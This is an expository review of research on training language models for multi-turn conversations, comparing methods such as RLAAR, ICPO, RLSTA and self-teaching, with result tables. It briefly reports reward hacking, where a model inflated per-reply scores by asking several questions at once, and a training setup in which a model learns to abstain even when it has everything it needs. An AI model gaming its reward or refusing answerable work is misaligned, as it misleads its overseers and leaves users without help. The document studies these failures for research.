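Unlike training on complete questions, training on conversations can reward a model for waiting, because each rollout is a whole exchange:

1. A simulated user sends the first piece of a task.
2. The model replies, and its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn.
3. The user sends another piece, and the model replies again, until the conversation ends.
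4. A checker scores the last reply or, in some methods, every reply.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user first asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. In later messages, the user adds that Steve eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and that a vine produces three a week. The couple eat 63 tomatoes a week, so the answer is 21 vines. An untrained model assumes in its first reply that Steve wants ten plants, and it answers 10 in its last reply.

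*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) points out that if a conversation gets a single reward at the end, a useful question and a redundant one get equal credit. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reduces this problem for a voice assistant by saving a conversation when it reaches a milestone, such as a correct series of tool calls, and sampling several continuations from there. The continuations share a history, so differences in their rewards reflect what the model did after that point.

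Scoring every reply can lead a model to exploit the scoring. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second model scored each reply in simulated conversations, and the trained model raised its average score with tricks such as asking several questions in one reply.

### Paying the model to hold back

RLAAR, a method by Li and colleagues, rewards only the last reply. The simulated user is a script that sends the pieces in order. In about 90% of training conversations, it sends every piece, and the last reply earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. The other 10% stop while pieces are still missing, and the last reply earns 1 only if it contains the word "Abstain".

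Suppose the conversation about vines has a 10% chance of stopping after the first message. Suppose also that if it continues, the model succeeds 70% of the time after abstaining on the first turn but 55% of the time after guessing, because the guess stays in its input.

| First reply | Reward if the conversation stops | Average reward if it continues | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.73 |
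| Guess | 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 |

Abstaining would earn 0.1 more reward than guessing even if the guess did no harm later. RLAAR samples four rollouts per problem. If the conversation stops after one message and only one rollout abstains, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three that guess get −0.58 each.

Early in training, long conversations rarely end in a correct answer, so training starts with complete questions and then splits them into two pieces. The number of pieces increases by one, up to a total of five, each time the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete questions.

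Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 2,000 mathematics and coding problems. The first two score columns below are averages over mathematics, code, database queries and calls to other software.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages | Abstains when pieces are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 → 60.1 | 34.6 → 41.3 | 23.0 → 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 → 77.5 | 41.1 → 58.8 | 30.5 → 67.6 |
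| Qwen3-8B | 80.9 → 81.4 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 33.5 → 73.4 |

Some of the gain comes from practice with conversations. Before training, the smallest model kept 58.8% of its single-message performance when the pieces came in separate messages. Training without the abstention reward raised this share to 64.3%, and the full method raised it to 71.9%.

The evidence for the gradual increase in length is less clear. The share was 63.2% without it but only 40.9% with a threshold of 60% instead of 80%, even though a lower threshold makes training more like having no stages. Results may therefore vary a lot between runs.

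### How a model learns never to answer

The share of conversations that stop early has to be small. Li and colleagues varied it for the 1.7B model:

| Conversations that stop early | Share of one-message performance kept | Abstains when pieces are missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When half of all conversations stop before the task is complete, the model abstains even when it has everything it needs. Suppose it can't tell whether the latest message completes the task, and would answer a complete task correctly 40% of the time. Abstaining then earns an average reward of 0.5, and answering earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If only a tenth of conversations stop early, abstaining earns 0.1 and answering earns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

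A model that could tell the two cases apart would do better than either fixed strategy, but writing "Abstain" is much easier to learn. GRPO also can't easily train the model out of abstaining, because once all four rollouts abstain on a complete problem, they all earn 0 and produce no update.

A reward of 0.5 for abstaining on any problem, complete or not, would be even worse, because a model that answers correctly less than half the time would earn the most by never answering.

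### Overconfidence after ordinary training

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, tested whether ordinary RLVR makes models answer too early. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on complete mathematics problems, then gave them conversations that began with incomplete problems. After training, the models answered directly more often and asked for clarification less often.

The ICPO method adds incomplete problems to the training data. DeepSeek-V3 creates them by removing one or two conditions from complete problems, and later classifies the responses of the model being trained. On an incomplete problem, the model earns a reward of 1 for asking a question, discussing the problem, hedging or declining to answer, and 0 for attempting an answer. On a complete problem, it earns 1 only for the correct answer. Training uses single prompts, so the model never sees its own earlier replies. Only the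 tests use a simulated user, which starts with a vague request and gradually supplies the missing conditions.

| Model | Training | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Mathematics over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| | Ordinary RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| | ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| | Ordinary RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| | ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

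Ordinary RLVR made the models more overconfident, but it also made their final answers in conversations more accurate, by 9.1 and 11.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the models getting better at mathematics. Their claim that RLVR makes models more lost in conversation therefore holds for how the models respond to incomplete questions, but not for their accuracy.

The paper also reports that ICPO improves on ordinary RLVR by about 75%, but that figure matches the average gain over the untrained models. The relative gains over ordinary RLVR are 26% and 17%.

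ICPO also keeps entropy higher than ordinary RLVR does, at about 0.3 compared with 0.1, which could itself make a model less rigid. The best of four other methods for preserving exploration or preventing collapse scored 51.6 on the 7B model, so higher entropy may explain part of ICPO's gain. The reward doesn't distinguish a question about the exact missing condition from a vague hedge.

### Single-turn anchors

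Abstaining doesn't help if the user gives a complete but mistaken description and corrects it later, because the model has good reason to answer at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute failures to models' tendency to stick to earlier replies, and designed RLSTA to handle both added and corrected details.

RLSTA trains only the last reply. The conversation before it is a recording, made in advance with a simulated user who sends pieces or corrections in a fixed order. The researchers kept 500 to 600 conversations per model, choosing those in which the model did worse than when it got the full question in one message. The reward for each of eight sampled replies is

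reward = correctness + (1/8) × anchor

anchor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the original model would give to the reply's n tokens if it saw the full question and no conversation.

In one example, John has therapy twice a week for six weeks, in two-hour sessions at $125 an hour, so he pays 24 × $125 = $3,000. An earlier reply included made-up insurance that covers 80%, and the untrained model repeats this and answers $600. Given only the full question, the model would be unlikely to mention insurance, so the tokens about insurance lower the anchor. A correct reply with an anchor of 0.8 would get a reward of 1.10, while the insurance reply with an anchor of 0.6 would get 0.075.

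The weight of 1/8 is small enough that a correct reply always gets a positive advantage if at least one of the eight replies is wrong. The anchor matters most when all eight are right or all are wrong, because it still distinguishes between replies that would otherwise produce no update.

The table gives scores before training, after plain GRPO on the same kind of data, and after RLSTA. All training problems were mathematical.

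| Model | Mathematics, details added | Mathematics, details corrected | Code, details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 → 63.6 → 71.5 | 60.3 → 73.4 → 74.5 | 22.0 → 19.0 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 → 80.3 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 83.6 → 82.2 | 31.2 → 33.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 77.2 → 83.9 → 90.3 | 81.4 → 88.2 → 89.8 | 37.0 → 47.2 → 55.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 → 60.8 → 64.9 | 58.5 → 62.0 → 64.0 | 14.0 → 19.0 → 20.5 |

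On mathematics with added details, plain GRPO produced roughly half to three-quarters of the gain, and the anchor added the remaining 4 to 8 points. The anchor made little difference when the user corrected details. This is surprising because sticking to old reasoning should do the most harm in that case.

RLSTA also helped when GPT-4o-mini chose what to reveal next instead of following a fixed script, raising Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 44.3 to 65.4. After the researchers trained an earlier version of Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, its mathematics score with reasoning on rose from 78.8 to 92.0.

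### A model that teaches itself

Imitating a stronger model is a poor alternative to these rewards, because stronger models also get lost in conversations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of performance it kept in conversations stayed at about 63%. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) instead uses the model itself as the teacher, without a reinforcement learning reward.

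They begin with SFT on conversations in which the assistant says what is missing and answers only at the end. Then they run two copies of the model:

1. The student goes through a conversation piece by piece and writes its own intermediate replies.
2. The teacher, a copy of the original model with fixed weights, gets all the pieces in one message and writes an answer.
3. Both copies give probabilities for each token of that answer, the student after its conversation and the teacher after the single message.
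4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities by comparing each set with their average. It is zero when the two agree, and 0.10 if the teacher gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% while the student gives each 50%. The student gets a target for every token of the answer, whereas GRPO gives a rollout one number.

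| Model | Original model, one message | Original model, several messages | After training, several messages | Share of original one-message score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

These scores are for 103 mathematics problems, with ten conversations each. The smallest model's gain came with a drop in its one-message score, from 60.2 to 52.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT alone reached 55.6, so the self-teaching stage added 16.1 of the 27 points. The share of conversations in which the model still gave no answer after the last piece also fell, from 22.2% to 3.3%, so it didn't learn to wait indefinitely.

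Telling a model to wait until every value is known works less reliably. This instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 44.7 to 31.3 but raised Phi-4's from 61.2 to 67.9.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method and compares it with reinforcement learning. The teacher sees the user's messages without the model's earlier replies, so it can also guide replies in the middle of a conversation. All the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B below had 100 updates on each of four tasks.

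| Training | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 |
| SFT | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 |

Two-thirds of MAIGO's lead over RLSTA comes from calls to other software, where MAIGO scored 46.8 and RLSTA scored 24.5. A short training run also favors methods with a target for every token, so reinforcement learning might catch up with more updates. Zheng and colleagues didn't include RLAAR, ICPO or *Found in Conversation* in the comparison.

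### New domains and long inputs

RLAAR trained on mathematics and code, but it also raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on database queries from 38.5 to 65.4 and on calls to other software from 35.0 to 49.3. On Qwen3-8B, the gains were 17.1 and 3.8 points. RLSTA trained only on mathematics but still improved all four models on code, though three of them by less than 7 points.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared RLSTA with the published RLAAR results for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four tasks, the model kept 74.4% of its one-message performance with RLSTA and 76.4% with RLAAR. RLSTA did better on mathematics and calls to other software, while RLAAR did better on code and database queries. Telling the RLSTA model that it could abstain raised its average to 77.3%.

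The transfer results for *Found in Conversation* are less direct, because Chen, Wu and Leskovec fine-tuned the models on 45 to 201 examples from each new domain. Qwen2.5-7B's score then rose from 39.7 to 70.9 on database queries and from 42.4 to 85.0 on calls to other software. They didn't give the original models the same fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. ICPO's multi-message tests covered only mathematics.

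RLSTA is the only one of these methods that was tested on long inputs. In the test, the model receives documents over several messages and summarizes them. Training raised the scores of three models by 5.0 to 7.7 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 44.6 to 44.1. When all the documents were in one message, scores changed by less than a point, so the models seem to keep their ability to summarize long inputs, at least at this length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the inputs as tens of thousands of tokens long, but inputs in the original version of the task were under 20,000 tokens. None of the studies tested inputs of 100,000 tokens or more.

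### What simulated users leave out

RLAAR's simulated user sends the next piece regardless of what the model says. A precise question gets the same response as a bare "Abstain", so the model learns to wait but has no incentive to ask good questions. A real user who received only "Abstain" might not know what to add.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that test users for tool-using agents normally have the full task in front of them. It trains agents under less ideal conditions by degrading the user's messages before the agent receives them. Simulators that imitate real conversations sound natural but are very bad at sticking to the assigned task, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains the assistant with simulated users but evaluates it with real people,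 measuring both the quality of the result and the effort required of them.

Simulated users also rarely consider a change and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added this behavior to 414 tasks. In one, a customer wants four bags, suggests two instead, then decides to keep four, so the total should stay at $300. The scores are averages for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

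| Conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete task in one message | 91.7 |
| Pieces over several messages | 55.4 |
| The same, with two clarifying questions from the user | 51.0 |
| The same, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9 |
| The same, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4 |

The drop from 91.7 to 55.4 may be exaggerated. On database queries, seven of the eight models, strong and weak alike, scored between 36 and 43 when the pieces came separately, so something in the test setup may have limited them all. The effect of a rejected change is easier to interpret because the correct answer stays the same. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the model's answer included the rejected change.

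Self-teaching can address this too, if the teacher is given the task as it stands after the user's decision. Chen, Chen and colleagues raised the average score of four smaller models from 40.3 to 51.1 this way, but Qwen3-8B's mathematics score after rejected changes fell from 37.9 to 23.3.
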